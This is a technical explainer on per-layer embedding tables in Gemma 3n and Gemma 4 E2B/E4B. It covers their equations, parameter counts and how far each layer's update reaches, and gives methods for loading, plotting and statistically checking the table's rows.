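# Inspecting and visualising per-layer embeddings in small multimodal language models

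## What per-layer embeddings are and which models use them

Per-layer embeddings (PLE), a component of some small language models, give each layer its own short vector for each piece of text in the input. They draw on a large lookup table stored alongside the model's ordinary weights. Google introduced them in 2025 with Gemma 3n, a family of freely downloadable models for phones and laptops. It used them again in 2026 in the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, which accept text, images and audio. In E2B, the table holds about half of the text parameters (the numbers learned during training).

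### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, each with its own number. The model first uses each token's number to look up a row in a table. That row is a vector called the input embedding, which is 1,536 numbers long in E2B and 2,560 in E4B.

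The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 35 in E2B and 42 in E4B. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For a given token, it computes a weight for each earlier position (in most of Gemma 4's layers, only for the most recent ones) and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by large matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between.

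Each of these two blocks computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, the output layer compares the hidden state with one vector for every entry in the vocabulary to score each possible next token. Gemma 4 reuses its input embedding table for this step, as Maarten Grootendorst of Google DeepMind notes in his illustrated guide to the models.

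With so many additions the numbers could drift to very different sizes, so Gemma 4 rescales the vectors on their way into and out of each block. The method is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. For a vector $x$ with $d$ numbers,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $g_i$ is a learned scale for coordinate $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vector (3, 4) with both scales set to 1. Its root mean square is about 3.54, so the result is roughly (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same answer. RMSNorm keeps the proportions between the coordinates, up to the learned scales, and throws the overall length away.

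In a model with per-layer embeddings, each token has a short vector for each layer. After a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks have added their outputs to the residual stream, the model scales the coordinates of that layer's vector according to the current hidden state, expands the vector to full width and adds it to the stream.

### Two things with one name

Many papers use "layer embedding" to mean the hidden state. For example, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, trains simple classifiers on "embeddings from different model layers", which it takes from the hidden states. A hidden state exists only while the model is running on a particular input, whereas the per-layer embedding table is stored in the model file.

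The sentence "The old bank faces the river bank" contains the token "bank" twice, assuming the word is a single token. After layer 20 of E2B, the hidden state at each "bank" is a list of 1,536 numbers, and the two lists differ because attention has mixed in different earlier words ("river" can affect only the second). The table row for "bank" at layer 20 is a list of 256 numbers, which is the same at both positions and in any other sentence. Layer 21 has a different row for "bank", which is also the same wherever the token appears. A layer-by-layer plot of hidden states therefore shows what the model computed about a word in its context, while a plot of table rows shows what training stored for the token regardless of context.

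A plot of stored vectors can look like a plot of hidden states, so a mix-up is easy to miss. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared the two kinds of vector in Gemma 2 27B, an older model with an ordinary input embedding table and no per-layer one. The comparison was between the arrangement of emotions in the table, read directly from the weight file, and their arrangement at layer 31. The two sets of pairwise similarities agreed at 0.882, where 1 is perfect agreement, and "afraid" and "scared" were already close neighbours in the table. Another signal had a correlation of only 0.179 in the table but 0.668 at layer 31. A plot of stored vectors may therefore show most of what a plot of hidden states would and still lack something that only computation adds.

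Grootendorst gives a simplified, hypothetical example of what a separate vector at each layer might be for. The row for "cat" at layer 2 might mark the word as a noun that a verb usually follows, while the row at layer 18 might relate it to "pet" and "feline". The example is not based on E2B's actual values, so the real rows would have to be inspected to see whether they divide up this neatly.

### Why small models adopted the table

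The reason was that phones have little fast memory. Neural networks run fastest on an accelerator, meaning a graphics processor or similar chip, which needs the network's weights in fast memory. Ordinary weights have to be there because the model multiplies by all of them to produce each new token. For E2B, at 16 bits per number, that is about 4.5 GB of weights per token.

The per-layer table is about as large, at 4.7 GB, but the model reads only 35 rows of 256 numbers from it for each token. That is 8,960 numbers, or roughly 18 KB. At twenty tokens a second, E2B would read about 360 KB a second from the table, which ordinary flash storage can supply. Copying out a row takes no multiplication, though fitting it into the residual stream does take some. *JTok* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in a related design, where parameters selected by token ID need almost no arithmetic and the overhead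 comes from fetching them.

The rows are also easy to fetch in time. They depend only on which token it is, not on anything the layers compute, so a device can start reading them as soon as the token is known. *L³* (2026), another design in this family, therefore keeps its tables in the main processor's memory and copies rows across while earlier layers run. *STAPLE* (2026) adds such tables to already trained models. With the tables in ordinary memory, one version generated text within 1.5% of the speed of the same kind of model without them.

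Early layers leave the least time to read their rows from slow storage. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines*, measured these reads on DeepSeek-V4.1, a much larger model with lookup tables at layers 1 and 14. On a server handling 128 conversations at once, a read from solid-state disks took 2 to 4 milliseconds. That was fast enough for layer 14, which needed its rows after about 9.3 milliseconds, but too slow for layer 1, which needed them after 0.3. For Gemma 4, they suggest dividing the table by layer, with the early layers' share in fast memory and the rest somewhere slower. A phone running a single conversation fetches far fewer rows per step, so the server's timings do not carry over directly, but the layers still need their rows in the same order.

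### From Gemma 3n to Gemma 4

Google previewed Gemma 3n in May 2025 and released it in full on 26 June. According to Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025), the two models have 5 and 8 billion parameters, but the main processor can handle the per-layer embeddings, which leaves about 2 and 4 billion core weights for the accelerator. The models are therefore called E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective".

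The per-layer embedding table accounts for only part of the difference between Gemma 3n E2B's loaded and effective parameter counts. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* lists more than 5 billion parameters loaded and an effective 1.91 billion, but the lower count also leaves out image and audio weights when a task doesn't need them.

Gemma 4 followed in April 2026 with four sizes. According to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, Google meant E2B and E4B for phones and small boards such as the Raspberry Pi, and the 26B and 31B models for workstations. A 12B model came later, with the same decoder structure as the 31B model, according to Google's *Gemma 4 12B*. Only E2B and E4B have per-layer embeddings.

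It is less clear why the larger models don't use per-layer embeddings. Sebastian Raschka, who has written his own implementation of E2B and E4B, sees nothing in the design that restricts it to small models. He guesses that big models already have so much capacity that the extra vectors would add little, and that they can also add parameters with little extra computation by using a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. He also notes that outsiders have to rely on Google's claims about the benefit, since he knows of no comparison with ordinary models of 2.3 or 5.1 billion parameters.

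Google has since dropped the table in one model that starts from Gemma 4. EmbeddingGemma 2, of October 2026, turns a whole text, image or recording into a single vector for search (a third sense of "embedding"). It still gives each layer its own input, but computes that input entirely from the main input embedding. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) say they dropped the table because it takes up memory and provides no direct signal for anything that isn't text. In their tests, the version without it scored slightly higher.

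Other developers have built similar tables, and the naming is again inconsistent. Huang and Liu also use "PLE" for a table in Qwen3.8, but that table's entries are for runs of two or three tokens, and it feeds a single layer near the bottom of the network. DeepSeek-V4.1's tables also use runs of tokens, and LongCat, another recent model, adds its version to the input embedding before the first layer. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) describes an experimental model that is closer to Gemma because it feeds token-specific vectors into every layer. None of these is interchangeable with the Gemma table, where each row belongs to exactly one token at exactly one layer.

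### Counting the parameters

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists both models' text parameters in three parts. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Part | E2B | Share | E4B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer table | 2,340M | 50.8% | 2,820M | 38.0% |
| Main embedding table | 400M | 8.7% | 670M | 9.0% |
| Other text weights | 1,870M | 40.6% | 3,940M | 53.0% |
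| All text parameters | 4,610M | | 7,430M | |

The per-layer table holds 256 numbers for each token at each layer. E2B has 262,144 tokens and 35 layers, so its table holds 2,349 million numbers. E4B has 42 layers, which brings its table to 2,819 million. The table's size doesn't depend on the model's width, so it grows by only a fifth from E2B to E4B, while the other text weights more than double. The table therefore makes up a larger share of the text weights in the smaller model.

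Published figures for the table's share of the model differ because authors count different things. *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the table at 45.8% of E2B and 35.2% of E4B. These percentages are lower because they are shares of the complete model file, which includes the image and audio encoders (the networks that turn pictures and sound into vectors).

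"Effective" parameters are the text parameters minus the per-layer table. For E2B that is 400M plus 1,870M, or 2.27 billion, which Google rounds to 2.3. For E4B the parts come to 4.61 billion, a little above the official 4.5. (By coincidence, 4,610M is also E2B's total with the per-layer table included.) The main embedding table is also a lookup table, but it stays in the count because the output layer multiplies by all of it for every token the model writes, so it has to be in fast memory with the rest.

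The term is easy to confuse with the "active" parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token, but which ones it uses depends on the hidden state, so all 26 billion normally have to be loaded. In E2B and E4B, the parameters left out of the count can stay on slower storage.

Whether they stay there depends on the software. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives E4B's text-only footprint as 9.0 GB at 16 bits, which counts two bytes for each of its 4.5 billion effective parameters and leaves out the table. Liu and colleagues ran E4B on a desktop graphics card with the full table loaded, and the process used 18.57 GB, of which the table took 5.64 GB. With a version of the table about a hundred times smaller, the process used 13.05 GB. They also tested Google's official 4-bit release, which shrinks the ordinary weights but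 leaves the table at 16 bits, and the table took up more than two fifths of the 12.95 GB in use.

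## How a per-layer vector is computed and added to the model

Before the first layer runs, the model prepares all the per-layer vectors for the input, which in E2B means 35 for each token. Each layer then uses its own vector for each token. The steps below follow the Gemma 4 code in Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face (2026). Layer numbers start at 0, as in the code, so E2B's layers run from 0 to 34.

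Developers of other programs have had trouble reproducing these steps. Hugging Face's *[Gemma4] Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline*, a change that added explanations to the code, describes the mechanism as "complex and underdocumented" and hard for projects such as llama.cpp to implement correctly. Most of the difficulty is in the scaling factors, some of which matter much more than others.

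### Preparing the vectors

The Transformers library stores the per-layer table as a matrix with 262,144 rows, one for each token, and 8,960 columns. A single lookup fetches a token's whole row, which the code splits into 35 blocks of 256 numbers, one for each layer.

Some blog posts wrongly give 305 numbers per table row. The mistake probably comes from subtracting E2B's 2.3 billion effective parameters from its official total of 5.1 billion and dividing the remaining 2.8 billion by the number of token-layer pairs (262,144 × 35, or about 9.2 million). But that remainder includes about 455 million parameters in the image and audio encoders, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists separately from the table.

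Write $T_{t,\ell}$ for the 256 numbers stored for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The model multiplies them by the square root of 256:

$$r_{t,\ell} = 16\,T_{t,\ell}$$

The projection component starts from the main input embedding instead. If $E_t$ is the token's row in the main embedding table, the input embedding is $x_t = \sqrt{1536}\,E_t$, or about 39.2 times the stored numbers. This is also the starting value of the residual stream. For each layer, a learned matrix $W_\ell$ with 256 rows and 1,536 columns turns $x_t$ into 256 numbers, which the model then rescales and normalises:

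$$c_{t,\ell} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(\frac{W_\ell\,x_t}{\sqrt{1536}}\right)$$

Each layer has its own matrix, but all 35 share the same 256 learned scales in the RMSNorm. The per-layer vector is the scaled sum of the two parts:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{r_{t,\ell} + c_{t,\ell}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the numbers about the same size. Two unrelated vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles, so if they have the same length, their sum is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either one.

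Leaving out this division would barely change the generated text, because a later RMSNorm normalizes the result's length. Dividing by $\sqrt{1536}$ makes equally little difference, because it cancels a factor in $x_t$ that the RMSNorm that follows would have removed anyway.

The factor of 16 sets the balance between the table row and the projection component. RMSNorm fixes the size of the projection component, up to its learned scales, but nothing normalises the table row. If a token's stored numbers have a root mean square of 1/16, scaling raises it to 1, the same as for a projection component whose learned scales are all 1. A token with much larger stored numbers gets a vector that consists mostly of its table row. Comparing the unscaled table row with the projection component makes the row look 16 times smaller than it is in the model.

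### Inside each layer

Call the hidden state after a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks $h$. The layer multiplies it by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which has 256 rows and 1,536 columns, and applies a nonlinear function to get one gate value for each coordinate of the per-layer vector:

$$g = \mathrm{GELU}(A_\ell\,h)$$

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. (Gemma 4 uses a close approximation.) GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, 2 becomes 1.95, −1 becomes −0.16 and −3 becomes about −0.004. A gate value can therefore make a coordinate several times larger, or flip its sign and shrink it.

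The Transformers code and E2B's configuration contradict two statements in documentation from Facebook Research: that the gate is a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, and that only E4B has per-layer embeddings.

The layer then multiplies the gate and the per-layer vector coordinate by coordinate, which the symbol $\odot$ stands for. A second learned matrix, $B_\ell$, expands the 256 products to the model's full width, and RMSNorm gives the per-layer update:

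$$u = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(B_\ell\,(g \odot v_{t,\ell})\big)$$

Finally, the layer adds the update to the hidden state and multiplies the total by a single number $s_\ell$, which is specific to the layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = s_\ell\,(h + u)$$

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google introduced this last number to keep the model's values within the range of fp16, a 16-bit number format that goes up to 65,504. The number rescales everything in the stream, including what earlier layers added, so an update from layer 5 reaches the output layer multiplied by every such number from layer 5 to layer 34. This makes it harder to compare update sizes between layers.

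For an input of $n$ tokens, the steps in E2B have these shapes:

| Step | Learned weights | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Main embedding, times √1536 | 262,144 × 1,536 | $n$ × 1,536 |
| Table lookup, times 16 | 262,144 × 8,960 | $n$ × 35 × 256 |
| Projection, division by √1536, RMSNorm | 8,960 × 1,536, plus 256 scales | $n$ × 35 × 256 |
| Sum, divided by √2 | none | $n$ × 35 × 256 |
| Gate in one layer | 256 × 1,536 | $n$ × 256 |
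| Coordinate-by-coordinate product | none | $n$ × 256 |
| Projection to full width, RMSNorm | 1,536 × 256, plus 1,536 scales | $n$ × 1,536 |
| Addition and block scalar | 1 number | $n$ × 1,536 |

Apart from the table, the mechanism has about 41 million weights, less than 2% of the table's size. The projection has 13.8 million, and the gates and expansions in all 35 layers have 27.5 million in total.

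Multiplying by $B_\ell$ adds up its 256 columns, each weighted by one of the products. Coordinate 7 of a per-layer vector at layer 20, for example, therefore always acts along the same column, whatever the token. Multiplying that column elementwise by the RMSNorm's learned scales gives the coordinate's write direction, a fixed direction in the residual stream. The token and the gate determine the size and sign of the update along each write direction.

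The final RMSNorm also keeps the update roughly the same size every time. If the gate halved all 256 coordinates, the update would stay the same, and if it brought 250 of them close to zero, the RMSNorm would scale up the remaining six. So the gate controls the mixture of write directions, while the layer's learned scales largely determine how much the layer adds. The exception is when the product is so close to zero that the tiny constant in the RMSNorm affects the result.

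Unlike the attention and feed-forward blocks, the gate does not normalise the hidden state first, so both the length and direction of the hidden state can change the mixture.

Schechter Vera and colleagues give equations for EmbeddingGemma 2 with the same sequence of gate, product, expansion and normalisation. In these equations, the projection component alone replaces $v$, and each per-layer vector has 512 numbers, the same as the model's width.

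### Why the vectors don't depend on context

For text, a per-layer vector depends only on which token it belongs to. Putting the equations for the first stage together shows why:

$$v_\ell(t) = \frac{16\,T_{t,\ell} + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_\ell\,E_t)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The token number $t$ selects $T_{t,\ell}$ and $E_t$, and everything else on the right-hand side is fixed once training ends. The equation doesn't include any other token or the token's position in the text. Gemma 4 handles word order inside the attention block and adds no position information to the input embedding. The code also computes all 35 vectors before it runs any layer, so no attention block has yet mixed in information from other tokens.

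The projection component could therefore be folded into the table. Someone could evaluate the equation once for each of the 262,144 tokens at each of the 35 layers, store the results, and discard the projection matrices. The new table would be the same size as the old one, and the model would give the same outputs for text, apart from rounding.

The projection affects how the vectors relate to one another. The table can store unrelated numbers for any two tokens, but the projection component comes from the main embedding, so tokens with similar main embeddings tend to get similar projection components. This may be useful for rare tokens, because training adjusts a token's table row only when that token occurs.

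The projection and the table row both depend on the token's identity, and neither depends on the sentence. The explanations in the Transformers code can mislead readers on this point, because they call the projection the "context-aware" component and the table row the "token-identity" component. A code comment by tikikun in *Gemma 4 E2B & Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE)* more accurately describes the projection as the "initial embedding perspective". The "context-aware" label makes more sense at image and audio positions, where the input embedding comes from an encoder that has already processed the picture or recording.

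The fixed link between tokens and embeddings also limits experiments that alter an input embedding to see how the output changes. A program can give Transformers input embeddings in place of token numbers, but the model still needs the numbers to look up rows in the per-layer table. The code recovers them by searching the main embedding table for an exact match to each input embedding. If a researcher has changed an embedding even slightly, there is no match and the code stops with an error.

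A researcher can avoid this by supplying the table rows separately, through the `per_layer_inputs` argument. The argument must contain only the table rows, already multiplied by 16. The name is confusing because the code later uses it for the finished per-layer vectors as well. Supplying finished vectors here would count the projection component twice, because the code adds that component afterwards.

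### The word "bank" in two sentences

Context enters through the gate because the gate depends on the hidden state. In the toy model below, the hidden state and the per-layer vector each have two coordinates, the matrices $A$ and $B$ leave vectors unchanged, and all the learned scales are 1. The numbers are invented, and "bank" is the last word of both sentences.

| | "She paid the money into the bank" | "They fished from the river bank" |
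|---|---|---|
| Per-layer vector $v$ | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden state $h$ | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Gate $g$ | (1.95, −0.16) | (−0.16, 1.95) |
| Product $g \odot v$ | (1.95, −0.32) | (−0.16, 3.91) |
| Update $u$ | (1.40, −0.23) | (−0.06, 1.41) |

The per-layer vector for "bank" is the same in both sentences, but the earlier words produce different hidden states. The gate therefore lets through mostly the first coordinate in one sentence and mostly the second in the other, so the updates point in almost perpendicular directions. RMSNorm gives both updates the same length, about 1.41, even though the product is twice as long in the second sentence.

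Because the gate's input is not normalised, the size of the hidden state affects the update. Shrinking the first hidden state to a tenth of its size, (0.2, −0.1), keeps its direction but changes the update to (1.11, −0.88). This happens because GELU treats small positive and negative numbers more alike than large ones, so it suppresses the second coordinate less.

In a real sentence, the clue has to come before the word, as it does in both of these. Even layer 0 can use earlier context, because it runs its attention block before it computes its gate.

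### How far an update reaches

A per-layer update changes the residual stream at its own position. It can affect other tokens only through the attention blocks of later layers.

In attention, a position's query is compared with an earlier position's key to compute the weight given to the earlier position's value vector. The model computes keys and values from the hidden state, so an update can affect later tokens only by changing a key or a value. Each layer adds its update after its attention block has run, so the update can first change keys and values in the next layer.

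To save memory on long inputs, the last 20 of E2B's 35 layers (layers 15 to 34, counting from 0) reuse keys and values from earlier layers. Four out of five layers in E2B are local and attend only to the most recent 512 positions, while every fifth layer (4, 9, 14 and so on) is global and can attend to the entire text so far. From layer 15 on, the local layers reuse the keys and values of layer 13, and the global layers reuse those of layer 14.

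Layer 14 is the last layer to compute new keys and values, and it does so before adding its per-layer update. The last update that can affect keys and values is therefore layer 13's.

| Layer that adds the update | Keys and values it can still change | Positions it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Those of every layer from the next one to layer 14 | Its own and any later one |
| 13 | Those of layer 14 only | Its own and any later one |
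| 14 to 34 | None | Its own only |

Within one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers), 21 of the 35 updates for a token affect only that token's position. They change the position's queries in later layers, and therefore what it collects from earlier positions. They also change the inputs to later feed-forward blocks and the scores for the next token.

When the model continues a prompt, however, it uses only the scores at the last position. At earlier positions, the updates from layer 14 on affect only scores that the model never uses. For example, changing the layer-20 table row for the third token of a long prompt can't change the reply, but changing its layer-5 row can. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the lookup fetches 35,000 table rows, but only 14,021 of them can influence the next token: 14 for each token in the prompt, plus the other 21 for the last one.

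The late rows matter again once the model starts generating text, because each new token becomes the last position and all 35 of its updates can affect the choice of the next token. They also matter in training, where the model normally has to predict the next token at every position in a text.

The same reasoning applies to other models with this arrangement. If the last $K$ of $L$ layers reuse keys and values, updates from layer $L-K-1$ onward stay at their own token position. In E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values, so the cut-off is layer 23, and 19 of the 42 updates can't reach other tokens within the same pass.

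### The Gemma 3n version

Gemma 3n prepares its per-layer vectors in the same way, also with 256 numbers per layer, but adds them to a different kind of residual stream. It has four parallel streams at each position, each 2,048 numbers wide. This scheme, called AltUp (for "alternating updates"), gives the model more room to store information without needing wider attention and feed-forward blocks, because those blocks process only one of the streams.

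At the start of a layer, the model mixes the four streams using learned weights to predict a new value for each. It then runs the attention and feed-forward blocks on one of them, the active stream, and compares the result with the prediction for that stream. The model adds the difference to all four as a correction, in varying proportions.

The per-layer path comes after this correction. The model computes the gate from the active stream and forms the update much as Gemma 4 does, but adds it only to the other three streams. The update first reaches the active stream in the next layer, when the model mixes the streams again. After the last layer, the model combines all four streams into one, so the final layer's update also contributes to the output.

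A researcher who recorded only Gemma 3n's active stream just before and after this step would see no change and might conclude that the per-layer embeddings did nothing. Gemma 4 has a single stream, so the same measurement captures the whole update if taken before the block scalar, which Gemma 3n doesn't have.

Gemma 3n's later layers also reuse keys and values. In Google's Gemma library, the settings in *Gemma3n E2B* apply this to 10 of the model's 30 layers, and those in *Gemma3n E4B* apply it to 15 of 35. In both models, the updates from layer 19 on therefore do not reach other positions.

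## Reading and plotting the table without running the model

The per-layer table is part of the downloadable model file, so a reader can study it on an ordinary laptop without running Gemma. There appears to be no published analysis of its values. The nearest precedents are studies of ordinary input embedding tables, and most of their methods also work on the per-layer table.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives two reasons to look at stored vectors. Each vector belongs to a known token, which makes it easier to interpret, and relations between vectors don't depend on a particular input text. The second reason is a little weaker for Gemma 4 because the gate depends on context.

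### Loading one layer

One layer's share of E2B's table has 262,144 rows and 256 columns, which comes to about 134 MB at 16 bits per number. Layer $\ell$ occupies columns $256\ell$ to $256\ell+255$. Gemma's weights come in the safetensors format, which lets a program read those columns and leave the rest of the 4.7 GB on disk:

```python
from safetensors import safe_open

layer = 20
with safe_open("model.safetensors", framework="pt") as f:
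    name = [k for k in f.keys()
            if k.endswith("embed_tokens_per_layer.weight")][0]
    T = f.get_slice(name)[:, 256*layer : 256*(layer+1)].float()
```

The overview *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the table's dimensions as 262,144 × 256 × 35, but the file stores each token's values in 35 × 256 order. Code that reshapes a token's row to 256 × 35 mixes numbers from different layers without raising an error.

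The next step is to choose tokens. A few groups of 20 to 50 work well, such as months, countries, verbs and punctuation marks, plus some random tokens for comparison. It is best to fix the groups before looking at any plot. Each word has to be a single token. The tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) usually has separate entries, with different rows in the table, for a word with and without a space in front of it, so all the words in a group should be in the same form.

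### Table rows or full vectors

The code above loads only table rows. For text, a reader can also compute the full per-layer vectors, including the projection component, from stored weights. This takes the main embedding table (about 805 MB), the layer's projection matrix and the 256 shared scales.

Table rows are the right choice for studying what training stored in the table, and full vectors for studying what a layer receives. The results can differ, as an example with cosine similarity shows. This measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose the table rows for "cat" and "dog" are at right angles, giving a similarity of 0, while their projection components have a similarity of 0.8. If all four vectors are equally long and each row is at right angles to both projection components, the full vectors have a similarity of 0.4. A map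 of full vectors would then place "cat" near "dog" even though their table rows are not similar.

A third plot, showing only the projection components, helps separate these cases. If a cluster appears in this plot but not among the table rows, it comes from the main embeddings.

### Row lengths

The simplest plot shows the lengths of the rows at each layer, for example as the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. After the model's scaling, a stored row of length 1 is as large as a projection component whose learned scales are all 1, and a row of length 3 would make up most of the per-layer vector. The actual scales may not be 1, so the plot should include the measured size of the projection components at each layer.

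The plot doesn't show which layers make the largest updates, because the last RMSNorm in the per-layer path removes the overall length.

Token frequency also affects length. Common words get far more training updates than rare fragments, and some vocabulary entries, such as those reserved for later use, may never have appeared in the training text. The rows for these unseen entries stay near their starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method steadily reduces all weights, so they may cluster tightly for reasons unrelated to meaning. They are a useful reference, because an ordinary token whose rows look like these at most layers is probably undertrained.

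Colouring the points by frequency makes this visible. Token counts from any large public collection of text are good enough for the purpose.

### Nearest neighbours

A token's neighbours at one layer can be found by subtracting the average row from every row, scaling each row to length 1, and computing the dot product of the token's row with all the others. The highest scores belong to the nearest neighbours. Repeating this at all 35 layers gives 35 lists, and the number of tokens two lists share is a fair measure of how much the neighbourhood changes between those layers.

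Subtracting the average matters because embedding vectors often share a large common component. If every row were the sum of the same common vector and its own unrelated vector of equal length, any two tokens would have a similarity of about 0.5 and would therefore look related.

A list of ten nearest neighbours always has ten entries, however distant they are. In a random table of E2B's size, a token's nearest neighbour would typically have a similarity of about 0.28, because there are 262,143 candidates. A similarity of 0.3 in the real table is therefore weak evidence that two tokens are related, so the lists should always include the similarities.

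Rare tokens are likely to have the least reliable nearest-neighbour lists. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens in film reviews with their nearest neighbours in the embedding table of BERT, an older language model. Replacing a rare token shifted the embedding further than replacing a common one, and they suggest that common tokens are more likely to have a close match. But they chose neighbours by angle and measured the shift by distance, so longer vectors for rare tokens could explain part of the difference.

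Their lists also show that neighbours do not always have similar meanings. The closest tokens to "ashamed" were "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". "Proud" is nearly the opposite of "ashamed", but the two words appear in similar sentences. For Gemma, with its large multilingual vocabulary, many neighbours will probably be capitalised forms, plurals and translations of the same word. It may be worth filtering these out to see which other neighbours remain.

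### Maps in two or three dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. The vectors can then be plotted along the first two or three directions. Points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the original space, but points that look close may differ in directions the plot leaves out.

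A two-dimensional PCA plot can leave out much of the variation. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, a study of emotions in Gemma 2 27B, the first two components of the vectors made from the input embedding table covered 37.6% of the variation, so a plot of them would have left out more than 60%. Any PCA plot of per-layer rows should be labelled with the percentage of variation it covers.

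*Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings* is a good small example of the method because Gemma models split numbers into single digits, which leaves only ten tokens to plot. The post applies PCA to the input embeddings of these tokens. The embedding table holds 170 million of the model's 270 million parameters. In the three-dimensional plot, 0 lies apart from the other digits, and 1 to 9 seem to form a circle in numerical order. The words "zero" to "nine" have a roughly parallel arrangement.

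The order is unlikely to be an accident. There are 20,160 ways to arrange nine points around a circle, not counting rotations and mirror images, so a random arrangement would rarely produce it. The circle is less certain, because it was judged by eye and the post reports no control. PCA often bends a simple sequence into an arc when neighbouring numbers are similar and the similarity fades over longer gaps. On a true circle, 9 would also be close to 1, which can be checked in the original vectors. The same test on Gemma 4 would take ten rows at each layer and could show whether the order appears in all 35 slices or only some.

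t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that try to keep each point near its original neighbours. They are good at revealing small groups, but they distort longer distances. The gap between two clusters and the apparent size of a cluster are not reliable, and the picture changes with the settings and the random starting point.

*Visualising large language model embeddings* (Macijauskas, 2024) applies t-SNE to 2,000 tokens from BERT's embedding table and highlights groups such as months, numbers and countries, which form visible clusters. It uses a single random seed and no control, which is fine for a tutorial but makes it hard to tell how much of the rest of the map reflects real structure in the embeddings.

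In the emotion study, Adam Hollowell treats his UMAP plot more cautiously, calling it "illustrative only" and basing his claims about neighbours on similarities between the original vectors. He also sorted 171 emotions into ten clusters 50 times, using a different random seed each time. Agreement between two runs averaged 0.686, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 is the level expected by chance. Emotions in the tight cores of the clusters stayed together, but many near the edges changed group. A reader who finds clusters among per-layer rows can run the same check in a few minutes.

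### Shuffled and random tables

A plot of the table means little without a control. The easiest control is to keep the vectors and shuffle the token labels. For example, to test whether months are closer together than other tokens, one can compare their average similarity with that of thousands of random groups of the same size. Drawing the random tokens from the same frequency range as the months prevents frequency from producing the result.

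To test the shape of a map, one can plot a random table with the same mean, the same spread in each column and the same row lengths, using the same settings. Any clumps or curves that also appear in the random version come from the method. Shuffling labels does not test the shape, because the points stay where they are.

With 35 layers and several groups of tokens, some plots will look striking by chance. The control should therefore repeat the whole search. For example, if the claim is that months cluster best at layer 12, the comparison should use each shuffle's best result over all 35 layers.

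Hollowell used shuffled labels to test whether the main directions in his hidden-state vectors matched human ratings of emotions. None of 5,000 shuffles reached the correlations observed at layer 31. His comparison with the input embedding table is the closest published precedent for Gemma's per-layer table. He averaged the embeddings of all tokens from the 50th onward in each of 205,200 short stories, averaged again over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the overall mean, rather than looking up the row for each emotion word. The result reflects the vocabulary of stories about fear or joy more than the words "fear" and "joy".

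The main direction in these averages correlated at 0.479 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.720 at layer 31. The table's weak correlation with how energetic each emotion is, described earlier, is hard to distinguish from zero because the ratings covered only 45 emotions.

The same calculation needs only lookups and averages, so it would also work on Gemma 4's table at each layer. It would give 35 correlations for pleasantness, one per layer, and show whether the table stores this information evenly or mostly at certain depths.

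### Why single coordinates matter

In an ordinary embedding table, a single coordinate usually has no special meaning. The model mostly processes the vectors with matrix multiplications, so rotating all the vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would give nearly the same model with completely different coordinates.

The gate prevents this for per-layer vectors because it multiplies each coordinate separately. For example, the product of the vector (1, 2) and the gate (1, 0) is (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (−0.71, 2.12) and (0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 1.5). Rotating this back gives (0.71, 1.41) instead of (1, 0). Changing the other matrices generally cannot correct the difference, so the model depends on the particular coordinates it learned in training.

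Some changes do leave the output the same:

- **Signs.** Flipping the sign of coordinate 7 in all of a layer's table rows has no effect if the matching row of the projection matrix and the matching column of the output matrix $B_\ell$ also change sign.
- **Order.** The coordinates can swap places if all the matching weights move with them. Because the layers share the 256 scales in the projection's RMSNorm, the new order normally has to be the same in every layer. Coordinates with equal scales can swap within a single layer.
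- **Units.** Doubling coordinate 7 in every table row and doubling its shared scale has no effect if column 7 of every $B_\ell$ is half as large.

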